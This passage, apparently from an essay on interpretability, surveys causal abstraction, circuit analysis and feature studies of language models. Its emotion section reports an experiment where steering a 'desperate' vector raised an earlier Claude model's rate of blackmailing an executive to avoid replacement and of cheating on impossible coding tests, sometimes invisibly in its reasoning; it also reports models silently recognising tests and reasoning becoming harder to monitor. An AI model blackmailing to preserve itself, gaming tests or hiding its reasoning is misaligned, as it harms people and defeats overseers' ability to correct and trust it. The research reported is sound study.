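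If the location holds x + y, the network should add the source's 4 + 5 to the base's 3 and output 12. If it holds y + z, the network should add the base's 1 to the source's 5 + 7 and output 13. An output of 6 would mean the location has no effect, and 16 would mean it carries all three numbers.

| What the location holds | Answer with source (4, 5, 7) | Answer with source (6, 5, 7) |
|---|---|---|
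| x + y | 12 | 14 |
| y + z | 13 | 13 |
| x + z | 13 | 15 |

One swap is rarely enough to test a hypothesis. The source (4, 5, 7) doesn't distinguish y + z from x + z, although (6, 5, 7) does. In Geiger and colleagues' illustration, the source is (4, 5, 6), for which all three hypotheses predict 12. The 1,000 possible inputs give a million ordered pairs of base and source, and the hypothesis has to predict the network's output after the swap correctly for every pair.

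Even a million successful swaps would not prove that the location holds the sum, because a location that held 4 and 5 separately would also produce 12. The researcher can check this by swapping smaller parts of the location. If some part carries only x, the network has not yet done the addition, and swapping that part should give 4 + 2 + 3 = 9.

### The definition

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give a general definition. They treat both the network and the algorithm as sets of variables, with a rule for computing each variable from others. An alignment assigns each of the algorithm's variables its own group of units, together with a function that translates the activations of those units into a value of the variable. It ignores any units left over. Let τ translate the state of the whole network in this way, and let ω(i) be the intervention on the algorithm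 that corresponds to an intervention i on the network. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every such i,

τ(state of the network after i) = state of the algorithm after ω(i).

Intervening on the network and then translating the outcome gives the same result as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm.

Trained networks seldom meet this standard perfectly, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) objects that this measure ignores all of the algorithm's variables except its output, and that researchers must propose a complete algorithm before they have studied the network. The second problem is serious because researchers cannot test an algorithm they have not thought of.

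### Why the test cannot separate 2x + 2 from 2(x + 1)

Interchange interventions cannot show whether the network that turns 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 4, 6, 8 and 10 doubles first or adds first. Suppose 1 is the base and 3 is the source. If the network doubles first, the source's intermediate value is 6, and adding 2 gives 8. If it adds 1 first, the intermediate value is 4, and doubling gives 8. Both results are the same as the network's normal output for 3.

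The same happens with every other pair, because the two halfway values, 2x and x + 1, determine each other. Raising the halfway value by 1 would distinguish the two procedures in theory, but an interchange intervention only inserts activations that the network produces for some input. And if a hidden unit holds 3x + 1, raising "the" halfway value by 1 has no clear meaning. Anderson's argument about mental images therefore applies inside the network too, since one can translate a representation and adjust the step that reads it without changing any prediction.

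Treating 2x + 2 and 2(x + 1) as the same algorithm seems reasonable at this level of detail. But treating procedures as the same whenever their outputs always match would be a poor general policy, because some such procedures carry different information partway through the computation.

### Comparing sentences

Geiger and colleagues tried their method on networks that read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". The correct answers came from a program that compares matching phrases, such as "baker" and "angry baker", and combines the results step by step. After training on such pairs, BERT, a transformer Google released in 2018, got 88.5% of new pairs right, while a recurrent network got 46.3% right.

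Geiger and colleagues suspected that BERT did better because it had learned something like the program's comparisons. A simpler case shows how to test this. "Every person sings" implies "every baker sings" because "person" is broader than "baker". If a researcher swaps in the relation between "poodle" and "dog", where the second word is broader, the network should stop treating the first sentence as implying the second.

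They took 1,000 sentence pairs that a network had classified correctly and made every possible swap between them at each location they considered. They then looked for the largest set of pairs in which every swap between members had the predicted result. For almost every phrase in the program, this set included a significant share of the 1,000 pairs in BERT but was much smaller in the recurrent network. For the relation between the sentences' objects, such as "bread" and "bread", the best location was in BERT's fourth layer, at the position of the adjective in the first sentence's object.

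They also used probes, small models trained to read a piece of information from a network's activations. The probes found the relation between the objects at nearly every location, but swaps had the predicted effect at only a few. BERT's answer therefore probably doesn't depend on most of what the probes found.

This is good evidence that BERT computes and uses some of these relations, but weaker evidence that it follows the whole program, because Geiger and colleagues tested one phrase at a time. They also chose each set of sentence pairs after seeing which swaps had worked, so their account can't be used to predict which sentences it covers.

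### Learning where to look

A network may spread two variables over the same units, in which case swapping whole units will mix them up. Geiger and colleagues' 2023 paper includes a small network that computes "A and B", where A and B are each 0 or 1. Its two hidden units hold A and B in coordinates tilted by 20 degrees:

- u = 0.94A + 0.34B
- v = −0.34A + 0.94B

The output unit undoes the tilt and answers 1 only if A + B is 2.

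Suppose the base has A = 1 and B = 0, and the source has A = 0 and B = 1. Swapping in the source's B should make both values 1 and change the answer from 0 to 1. But swapping the unit v gives a total of 1.77, and the answer stays at 0. To get the predicted answer of 1, the researcher has to rotate the two activations back by 20 degrees, swap the second coordinate, and rotate them forward again.

Nobody knows beforehand which rotation is right for a trained network. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which keeps the network's weights fixed and trains the rotation so that swaps have the predicted effect as often as possible.

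One task in that work was to decide whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The search found a perfect alignment with an algorithm that checks each pair and then compares the results. The representation of whether a pair matched did not break down into representations of the individual objects, so the network had already compared them by then. The search also found a perfect alignment for a task about whether one word implies another, but that representation broke down into the identities of the two words, like a location that holds 4 and 5 instead of their sum, 9.

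*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended the search to the language model Alpaca. The search now also learned how many dimensions each variable needs, which researchers previously had to find by trying different values.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) provide a useful check in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They trained networks to use one of two procedures that always give the same answer, "(A and B) or (B and C)" and "B and (A or C)". The intermediate values of one procedure do not determine those of the other. For example, if B and "A or C" are both true, "A and B" might be true or false. Sutter and colleagues then searched for each procedure in each network, using only rotations and similar maps.

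| Procedure that training built in | Accuracy for "(A and B) or (B and C)" | Accuracy for "B and (A or C)" |
|---|---|---|
| (A and B) or (B and C) | 100% | about 75% |
| B and (A or C) | about 65% | 100% |

In both networks the search favoured the right procedure, which no test of outputs alone could have done.

### Many explanations of one small network

A test can distinguish the right algorithm from one rival but not from many others. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied a network small enough for them to try every circuit. It had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Ways to compute this include "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

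Méloux and colleagues first started from the network, running every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed. They found 85 circuits that computed the function perfectly. For each one, they then listed the ways of reading its units as logic gates that were consistent with the activations. They found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total.

Next they took two algorithms and searched the network for units that might hold each algorithm's intermediate values. Both algorithms passed every interchange intervention, and there were 159 different ways in total to fit one or the other to the network.

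Méloux and colleagues repeated the first search on other networks. The median number of explanations rose from 38 in networks with two units per layer to 910,000 in those with five, and none of the networks had exactly one explanation.

These totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two different groups of units as two explanations. A network may also contain several circuits that can each perform the task. GPT-2 small seems to have such backups, since other heads compensated when Wang and colleagues ablated the name-movers. Descriptions of two different circuits can then both be true, though it would be wrong to call either one *the* mechanism. But this does not reconcile hundreds of interpretations of the same units, because at most one of them can be what those units compute, if the question has an answer at all.

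The problem may be smaller in networks trained on more demanding tasks. Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when they trained networks on more logic gates at once, up to four, which fits Cao and Yamins's idea that harder tasks leave fewer solutions. But a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s still had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

Choosing the smallest circuit would not settle which explanation is correct. As Méloux and colleagues point out, it would be odd to reject a completely different explanation because it uses one more unit. They suggest requiring researchers to justify what they leave out as well as what they include. Alternatively, researchers could accept several explanations if each helps people predict or control the network. Accepting several is sensible for an engineer, but it would not tell a cognitive scientist which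 steps the network follows.

### Searches too large to finish

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which gives about 2 × 10^43 possible sets of heads. Cleverer methods might avoid going through them all, but Méloux and colleagues cite work by Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham showing that many versions of the circuit-finding problem are computationally hard. On standard assumptions, no method can solve every case of these versions in a reasonable time.

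The result concerns the worst cases, and trained networks may well be easier to analyze. Researchers can also settle for a good circuit instead of the best one. But if they use a shortcut, as they must in a large model, they usually can't be sure they have found the smallest circuit or that no other circuit would pass the same tests.

### Finding any algorithm in any network

Distributed alignment search learns a map from activations to variables, and the more freedom the map has, the more of the work it can do itself. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task will pass the interchange test on any network that does the task, under these conditions:

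- The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, even an endless one, as texts can.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
- At every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network does the task correctly.

This is roughly because each input leaves its own pattern of activations, so an unrestricted map can recover the input from the pattern. The map can then run the researcher's algorithm itself and store the intermediate value in a separate coordinate. When it turns the coordinates back into activations after the swap, it can produce activations that lead to the required answer, even though the algorithm is in the map and not in the network. Kolen had made a similar complaint about state machines whose states depended on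 boundaries the analyst had drawn.

The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists, not that it can be learned. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn one for Pythia, a family of language models, on the name-choosing task that Wang and colleagues had studied. Their algorithm had a single variable, which recorded whether the sentence repeated the first or second name, and it output the other name. With a nonlinear map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% in models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

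### Restricting the map

One reply is to allow only rotations. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, with 410 million parameters, the accuracy of such maps rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, as one would expect of a method that finds what is there. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had yet found a causal variable stored nonlinearly in a pretrained large language model. But researchers who use only rotations would not find one, and some small recurrent networks do store sequences nonlinearly.

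Linear maps can also mislead researchers. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes maps that imitate the variable a researcher is looking for by linking causally unrelated features. In one test, a linear map with more freedom than a rotation could make it seem that the gender of a sentence's subject controls whether the verb is singular or plural. Rotations avoided some of these errors but failed to recover meaningful representations in tasks that needed a more flexible map.

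Researchers could instead prefer the simplest map that works. In the 410-million-parameter model, a nonlinear map with eight layers succeeded from the start of training, while maps with one or two layers succeeded only later. The simpler maps are therefore more informative. But nobody has a principled way to decide how much extra accuracy would justify a more complicated map.

The most convincing reply is to test the map on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues had tested their maps on new sentences, but with names that also appeared in the training data. When they used new names as well, the results for the nonlinear map changed.

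| Model with 410 million parameters | New sentences, familiar names | New sentences, new names |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Perfect or nearly perfect | No alignment found |
| Fully trained | Perfect or nearly perfect | Perfect |

The map for the random model had apparently learned something about particular names, whereas the trained model has a state that records which name is repeated, whatever the names are. A rotation also did fairly well on new names in the trained model. Testing on new names is a good practical answer to the theorem, but it depends on choosing the right kind of new input. New sentences alone had not revealed the problem, and in another task researchers may not know what a map could have memorised.

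### Judging by what the network learns fastest

Morrison proposes a criterion that doesn't require any map between the network's parts and an algorithm's steps. To decide whether a network implements 2x + 2 or 2(x + 1), he would retrain it on other tables and see which it learns faster. He reasons that a network can reuse its old algorithm if the new table requires only a small change to it.

| New table | Outputs for 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Changes to 2x + 2 | Changes to 2(x + 1) |
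|---|---|---|---|
| 4x + 2 | 6, 10, 14, 18 | One: 2x becomes 4x | Two: it becomes 4(x + ½) |
| 4(x + 1) | 8, 12, 16, 20 | Two: it becomes 4x + 4 | One: the first 2 becomes 4 |

(Morrison prints the last output in the second row as 18, but 4 × 5 is 20.) A network that had only memorised its four answers would have to change all of them to learn either table, so it should learn both equally fast.

Morrison trained two networks with layers of 1, 8, 4, 8 and 1 units on 2x + 2, starting from different random weights. Once their error was small, he retrained them on six other functions. The first network learned 4x + 4, 8x + 8 and 12x + 12 faster, while the second learned 4x + 2, 8x + 2 and 12x + 2 faster. By his criterion, the first network does not implement 2x + 2 but might implement 2(x + 1), and the reverse is true of the second. Interchange interventions could not have revealed this difference,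 since the two procedures give the same result for every swap.

The criterion makes a network's algorithm depend on its learning rule and training data, which Morrison acknowledges is a drawback. Two networks with identical weights could then count as using different algorithms because they would learn differently in future, even though they carry out the same calculation on every input today. Morrison argues that this is less objectionable than it sounds. It may be acceptable for a brain, which is always learning, but is hard to accept for a network whose weights will never change again.

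Counting the changes is also harder than the table suggests. In a network that adds first, the hidden unit has a weight of 1 on x. Changing that weight to 2 gives 2(2x + 1), or 4x + 2, so one change is enough for either table. Morrison could reply that "add one, then double" contains no such multiplication and that the measured speeds are what matter. But the speeds might also differ because the networks started with weights of different sizes. To rule this out, someone would have to test the criterion on networks whose algorithm is already known, as Sutter and colleagues did with rotations.

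### The assumption behind the tests

Searching for a network's algorithm makes sense only if the network has one that people could understand. Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi proposed the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which makes this assumption explicit for networks that generalise. They argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if the principle is true.

The experiment with new names gives the principle a little support, because the trained model handled unfamiliar names using a state that people can describe in a few words. But the algorithm tested had only one variable and left out how the model identifies the repeated name. Interchange interventions are also unlikely to refute the principle, because a failed test rules out only the algorithm and the alignments that researchers tried.

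## 2023 to 2026: explaining what language models are said to think

Interchange interventions can only test an algorithm that someone has already proposed. For most of what language models do, nobody has an algorithm to propose, so people instead say that the model knows a fact, plans a line of verse or feels desperate. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method for generating such proposals. They used it to trace how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024, arrives at its next word, and to look for the mechanisms behind several such descriptions.

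### Why single units mix meanings

One of Hinton's hidden units encoded a person's nationality, and another their generation. Most units in a language model are harder to label because each responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more concepts than it has units, so it represents each concept as a pattern across many units and uses each unit in many patterns.

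Suppose two units have to represent three concepts.

| Concept | Activation of unit 1 | Activation of unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1 | 0 |
| Baseball | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Paris | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Unit 1 responds to all three concepts, so no single label fits it. But a new unit that multiplies the two activations by 1 and 0 and adds the results gets 1 for cats and −0.5 for the others. If it turns negative totals into zero, it is active only for cats. Two more units can pick out baseball and Paris in the same way. The scheme fails when all three concepts occur together, because their patterns cancel out, so it suits concepts that rarely do.

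Researchers call these new units features. To find them in a real model, they train a second, much wider network. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained one to reproduce the output of a model's layers of hidden units with as few active features as possible. Their largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about a hundred were typically active at each token. People label a feature by reading the texts that activate it.

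### Attribution graphs

Substituting the features for the hidden units produces a replacement model, which is easier to read than the original but less accurate. For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement separately for each prompt, adding back whatever the features missed and copying the original model's attention patterns. The corrected model gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, but because the corrections guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

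With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on a later one is the first feature's activation times the strength of the connection between them. If the activation is 2 and the connection strength is 0.4, the effect is 0.8. An attribution graph is a diagram of these effects, leading from the prompt to the output. It can have millions of arrows, so a program removes the least important parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the amount of behaviour explained by about 20%. Researchers then group similar features by hand.

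*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) introduces the method with a prompt that takes two facts to complete. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to favour "Austin". The graph also contains a more direct path to the answer. The researchers then replaced the Texas features in the original model with California features, found using a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

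That swap is good evidence because only one outcome would have been right, as in an interchange intervention. Agreement with the graph about how one feature affects another is weaker evidence, because in these tests the researchers hold activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, and effects before that layer match the graph automatically.

The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from these successes. Even in those cases, the graphs cover a small fraction of what the model does. They also don't explain why an attention head attends to one position rather than another, and in an example about antonyms an important step seems to work by redirecting attention. The results therefore show that certain mechanisms exist in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but not how often the model uses them.

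### It adds

Given "calc: 36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95 by following two paths at once. One path estimates the size of the sum, with features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activating features for a sum near 92. The other finds the last digit, with features for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activating features for a sum that ends in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

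Lindsey and colleagues identified what these features respond to by running the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotting each feature's activation. A feature for a pair of last digits appears as a regular grid of points, and a feature for an approximate sum appears as a diagonal band.

The researchers also asked the model how it had got the answer. It described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, although the graph showed the same two paths as before. They think the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, separately from learning to do them. Pylyshyn warned that people sometimes invent their reasons afterwards, and the warning applies to language models too.

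The model's errors could provide further evidence. Someone who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85. The two-path method also gives 85 if its estimate is too low, but it gives 105 if the estimate is too high. If the account is right, the model's mistakes on such sums should include answers that are ten too high, which forgetting to carry would never produce.

The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 is also active in texts that contain no explicit sum. Volume 1 of the journal *Polymer* came out in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the model had to predict the year in a citation of volume 36, this feature helped it to predict 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for two numbers that both end in 9 changed the prediction to 1998, which matches the last digit of 9 + 9. The model therefore has a table of one-digit sums that it uses for different purposes.

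For two-digit sums, a description of this mechanism can largely replace the word "adds", because anything could carry out the steps. But nobody has explained how the model recognises that a citation requires addition, or how it picks the numbers to add.

### Rules of thumb and rotating circles

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) described addition differently in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, a study of open models including Llama 3 and GPT-J. They found hidden units that each respond to a simple pattern, such as one of the numbers falling within a certain range, and raise the scores of answers that fit it. They called the unordered collection of these rules of thumb a "bag of heuristics" and found that it accounted for most of the models' accuracy.

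Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, also studied GPT-J, along with two other models. They found that the models represent a number partly by its size and partly by its position on several circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. They proposed that the models add by combining positions on these circles, as the small transformers that learned modular addition do.

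These accounts may largely describe different parts of one process. On the circle that repeats every 10 numbers, 36 and 59 are at positions 6 and 9. Adding these positions gives 15, which wraps around to position 5, the last digit of the sum. A hidden unit that switches on only near position 5 would look like a rule of thumb for sums that end in 5. The number's size and the circle that repeats every 100 could supply the estimate. On this reading, Kantamneni and Tegmark describe how the models store numbers, while Nikankin and colleagues, and Lindsey and colleagues, describe what individual units and features do with them.

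The two teams disagree about whether a single procedure covers all sums. Moving a number one place around the circle of 10 should change the last digit of every sum by one if the model relies on the circles throughout, but of only some sums if it relies on a collection of separate rules. Both teams studied GPT-J, so the disagreement can't be due only to differences between models.

### It plans

After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph showed that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated them. Because a language model produces one token at a time, it could instead improvise the line and look for a rhyme only at the end, which is what Lindsey and colleagues had expected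 to find.

The "rabbit" features also promoted features that are active before comparisons such as "like a", which helped produce the word "like". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model used different words in the middle of the line, leading up to "habit" instead. Improvisation doesn't explain this, because an improvising model would not have selected the last word before writing the middle of the line.

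They also suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green" at each position in turn. This changed the last word only when they did it at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a planned word made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time.

| Word added at the line break | Second line |
|---|---|
| None | Illuminating the peaceful night |
| Green | Upon the meadow's verdant green |
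| Rabbit | Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit |

Neither "green" nor "rabbit" rhymes with "light". The model rearranged its line to reach the added word, and in this case at least, nothing it did later in the line restored the rhyme.

According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning in their work on rhyming. The model has to predict the rhyming word before writing it, and that prediction has to affect which word it writes. Claude 3.5 Haiku meets both conditions in this couplet, as well as a stricter one, that the planned word also shapes the words before it. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. In the others, the model may not have planned the rhyme, or the features they could identify may not have captured the plan. *Latent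 Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that this kind of unwritten planning appears as models get larger, so a result for one model may not hold for a smaller one.

These experiments partly explain what it means to say that the model "plans". In the couplet, the model represents a possible last word at the line break and uses it to choose the words in between. People often mean more by planning, such as comparing several options and picking the best. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active together, but this doesn't show that the model compared how well the two lines would turn out, and the graph doesn't show the steps by which the model selected "rabbit".

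### It knows whether it knows

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. When asked about Michael Batkin, a name it does not recognise, it apologises and says it can't find a record of him. These responses alone could suggest that the model checks its memory and notices when the answer is missing.

Lindsey and colleagues found a simpler arrangement, in which any question put to the assistant activates "can't answer" features by default and an unfamiliar name activates them further. A familiar name activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" ones and let the model reply. When they activated the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they inhibited those features in the question about Jordan, it sometimes gave an uncertain reply such as "Hypothetical".

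This mechanism fails when the model recognises a name but can't recall the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and inhibiting them enough made the model decline to answer. For the less famous researcher Josh Batson, none of these features were active, and the model replied that it couldn't confidently name a paper.

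In these cases, whether the model answers depends heavily on whether it recognises the name. That is a useful clue to whether it has the fact, but the model can recognise a name without having the fact, so "it knows whether it knows" was partly wrong. The circuit is also incomplete. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and the researchers had to push features well beyond their normal activations to get interesting effects.

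### It has an emotion

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (April 2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues looked for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 without using attribution graphs.

1. Choose 171 words for emotions, such as "calm" and "desperate", and have the model write 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character feels that emotion.
2. Record the model's activations for each emotion's stories and average them.
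3. Subtract the average for all the emotions. The resulting list of numbers is the emotion's vector.

They also removed patterns common in neutral text. To check that the vectors did more than detect emotional words, they changed only the dose in sentences such as "I just took X mg of tylenol for my back pain". The activations changed with the danger of the dose.

They then tested whether the vectors affect behaviour by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations or subtracting it from them. The model chose between two activities at a time, and they converted its choices into Elo ratings, as used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a gain of 212 points means that the model would choose an activity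 77% of the time instead of 50%.

In another test, the model played an AI system at a company. It read emails revealing that another system would soon replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. The final version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 never resorted to blackmail because it so often recognised the scenario as a test, so Sofroniew and colleagues used an earlier version.

| Change to the model, at strength 0.05 | Share of runs with blackmail |
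|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Add "desperate" | 72% |
| Subtract "desperate" | 0% |
| Add "calm" | 0% |
| Subtract "calm" | 66% |

Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effect of "desperate" can't simply come from making the text more negative. On programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, the model cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers subtracted "desperate" at strength 0.1, and about 70% of the time when they added it at the same strength. In one example, the model cheated without any sign of desperation in its written reasoning, so reading that reasoning would not have revealed the influence of "desperate".

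These results are strong evidence of what the vectors do, but much weaker evidence that Claude Sonnet 4.5 is ever desperate. The vectors mostly reflect whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, and the researchers found no lasting state that belongs to the assistant. The same vectors are active for the user and for characters in stories. Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for behaviour modelled on that of a person with an emotion, and they do not claim that the model feels anything. Goldenberg (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, compares these states with what is known about emotions in living things and asks what it would take for them to serve the same functions.

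*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) objects that steering would work even if the model had learned only the concept of desperation from human writing. The model uses such concepts to predict text, so changing them changes what it writes. Better evidence would be a state that follows the system's own history and circumstances and that human emotion concepts do not fully explain. Sofroniew and colleagues report one suggestive case, in which the "desperate" vector became active during a long programming session when the model wrote that it had used 501,000 tokens and still had work to do. The model was in that situation, but it had also just described it in text, and a story about someone running out of time might well activate the same vector.

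The researchers have found a direction in the activations that makes blackmail more likely, but they have not traced the steps from reading the emails to desperation, or from desperation to the threat.

*Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (Shou and Guan, 2026) comes closer to breaking an emotion into parts. Shou and Guan studied jealousy in eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using stories in which someone does badly while a peer does well. Psychologists think this kind of jealousy depends on how superior the other person is and how much the area matters to one's sense of self. As a control, the study used the day of the week, which should make no difference. It found that the models represent jealousy roughly as a weighted sum of the two factors. This resembles the functional analysis of a capacity into simpler ones. But the capacity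 here is judging how jealous someone in a story would be, which a model can do without being jealous.

### From mechanisms back to beliefs

All these studies start with a mentalistic description and look for a mechanism. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes going the other way, from a system's internals to what it believes and wants. He thinks a list of active concepts is not enough, because a system with active features for "kill" and "humans" might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a whole proposition is not enough, because a system that believes an earthquake has happened is very different from one whose goal is an earthquake.

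His proposed challenge is to build a thought log, a program that takes the facts about how an AI system works and lists the system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, an 80% confident judgement that a certain queen move will win, and the resulting goal of making that move.

To write such a log, we would need to know what makes an internal state mean one thing and not another. Chalmers describes two principles that philosophers often use. One is that a state represents whatever it carries information about, so a unit that is active when cats are present represents cats. The other is that what a state represents depends on how the system uses it, so a unit represents cats if activating it makes the system talk about cats or look for them. He thinks a good theory will probably need both.

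The "known answer" features show how hard it can be to combine information and use when interpreting a feature. They are active for Karpathy even when the model lacks the relevant fact, so judging by the information they carry, they seem to mean "I recognise this name". But they also stop the model from declining, so judging by their use, they seem to mean "I can answer this question". The log would contain a true belief about Karpathy on the first reading and a false one on the second. Lindsey and colleagues' experiments describe what the features do but don't settle which entry is correct.

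Chalmers also considers how far existing methods could go towards a thought log.

| Method | What researchers have done with it | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing, which restores activations to find where a model stores a fact | Changed a model so that it puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome | Handles one fact at a time, and the edited model does not name the Eiffel Tower when asked about a tower in Rome |
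| Probes, checked by interventions | Read the state of the board in a network that plays the game Othello | Someone must already know which propositions are true in order to train the probe |
| Sparse features | Found millions of concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge | Gives concepts more readily than whole propositions, and seldom shows whether something is a belief or a goal |
| Chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers | Obtained whole sentences without any decoding | The sentences may be false or leave out important steps |

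Some researchers have begun to join concepts into propositions. Chalmers cites work by Jiahai Feng and colleagues, who trained one probe to find names and another to find countries, and used a third to match each name to its country. From a short text, they could recover statements such as "Greg lives in Italy". The method still works only for the kinds of statement the researchers prepared it for.

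A complete log might be infinite, since anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that either it is raining or the moon is made of cheese. Chalmers suggests recording only the active attitudes or the most important ones. Many philosophers also hold that what a belief is about depends partly on the world outside the believer. If so, two systems with identical internals could have different beliefs, and the log would have to either include information about each system's surroundings or leave out this part of the content.

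Chalmers argues that even if AI systems have no beliefs to record, a log can use broader notions of model and goal, in the sense in which a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. Researchers can then proceed without settling whether AI systems have minds, but the results are less informative. People could use a log of such goals to help predict what a system will do, but not to learn whether it wants anything as a person does.

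Chalmers accepts that an algorithm will often predict a system's behaviour better than a list of its beliefs and goals. He argues that the list is still useful because it can give reasons for an action and show similarities that are hard to see in a long calculation. Recovering algorithms is compatible with describing beliefs and goals, because of the four claims that people call reduction, only elimination would require giving up the mental terms.

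### Newer attempts to read a model's thoughts

Some methods published in 2026 produce something like entries in a thought log. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues describe one in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). They train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another copy to reconstruct the activation from that description. A more accurate reconstruction implies that the description preserved more of the activation. They used the method on Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. While checking Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which, by their account, the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

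Unlike most of the methods Chalmers reviewed, this one produces whole sentences without anyone choosing the propositions first. But its training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true descriptions. The describer is also a full language model, so it might infer something from an activation that the original model never computed. Sutter and colleagues' result about unrestricted maps raises the same worry, since a powerful enough interpreter can perform the computation itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with other methods, which provides better evidence than the plausibility of the sentences.

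Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal patterns that represent concepts a model is ready to put into words. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains that each pattern is linked to a particular word, which the model may never write. Claude can report these patterns when asked and change them on request, but its other internal patterns are less reportable. If the two paths Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59 are among the less reportable patterns, that might explain why it could not describe how it did the addition. Identifying the word linked to a pattern does not settle Chalmers's question, because a pattern linked to "blackmail" could be part of a plan, a fear or a refusal.

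What a model writes is also becoming a less complete record of its reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) cites the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which Anthropic reports that the model is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has likewise reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey gives this as one reason why Anthropic's interpretability team, which long aimed to decompose models completely, now works more on detecting what models do not write down.

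## 2022 to 2026: cognitive science and mechanistic interpretability compared

Anyone who hopes to decompose a language model completely wants a list of the steps that produce its behaviour, as Newell and Simon wanted for their student. Several groups pointed out this resemblance in 2024. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, described a "joint grand challenge" for scientists who study brains and scientists who study networks. Both want to explain how mechanisms spread over many neurons or units give rise to complex thought and behaviour.

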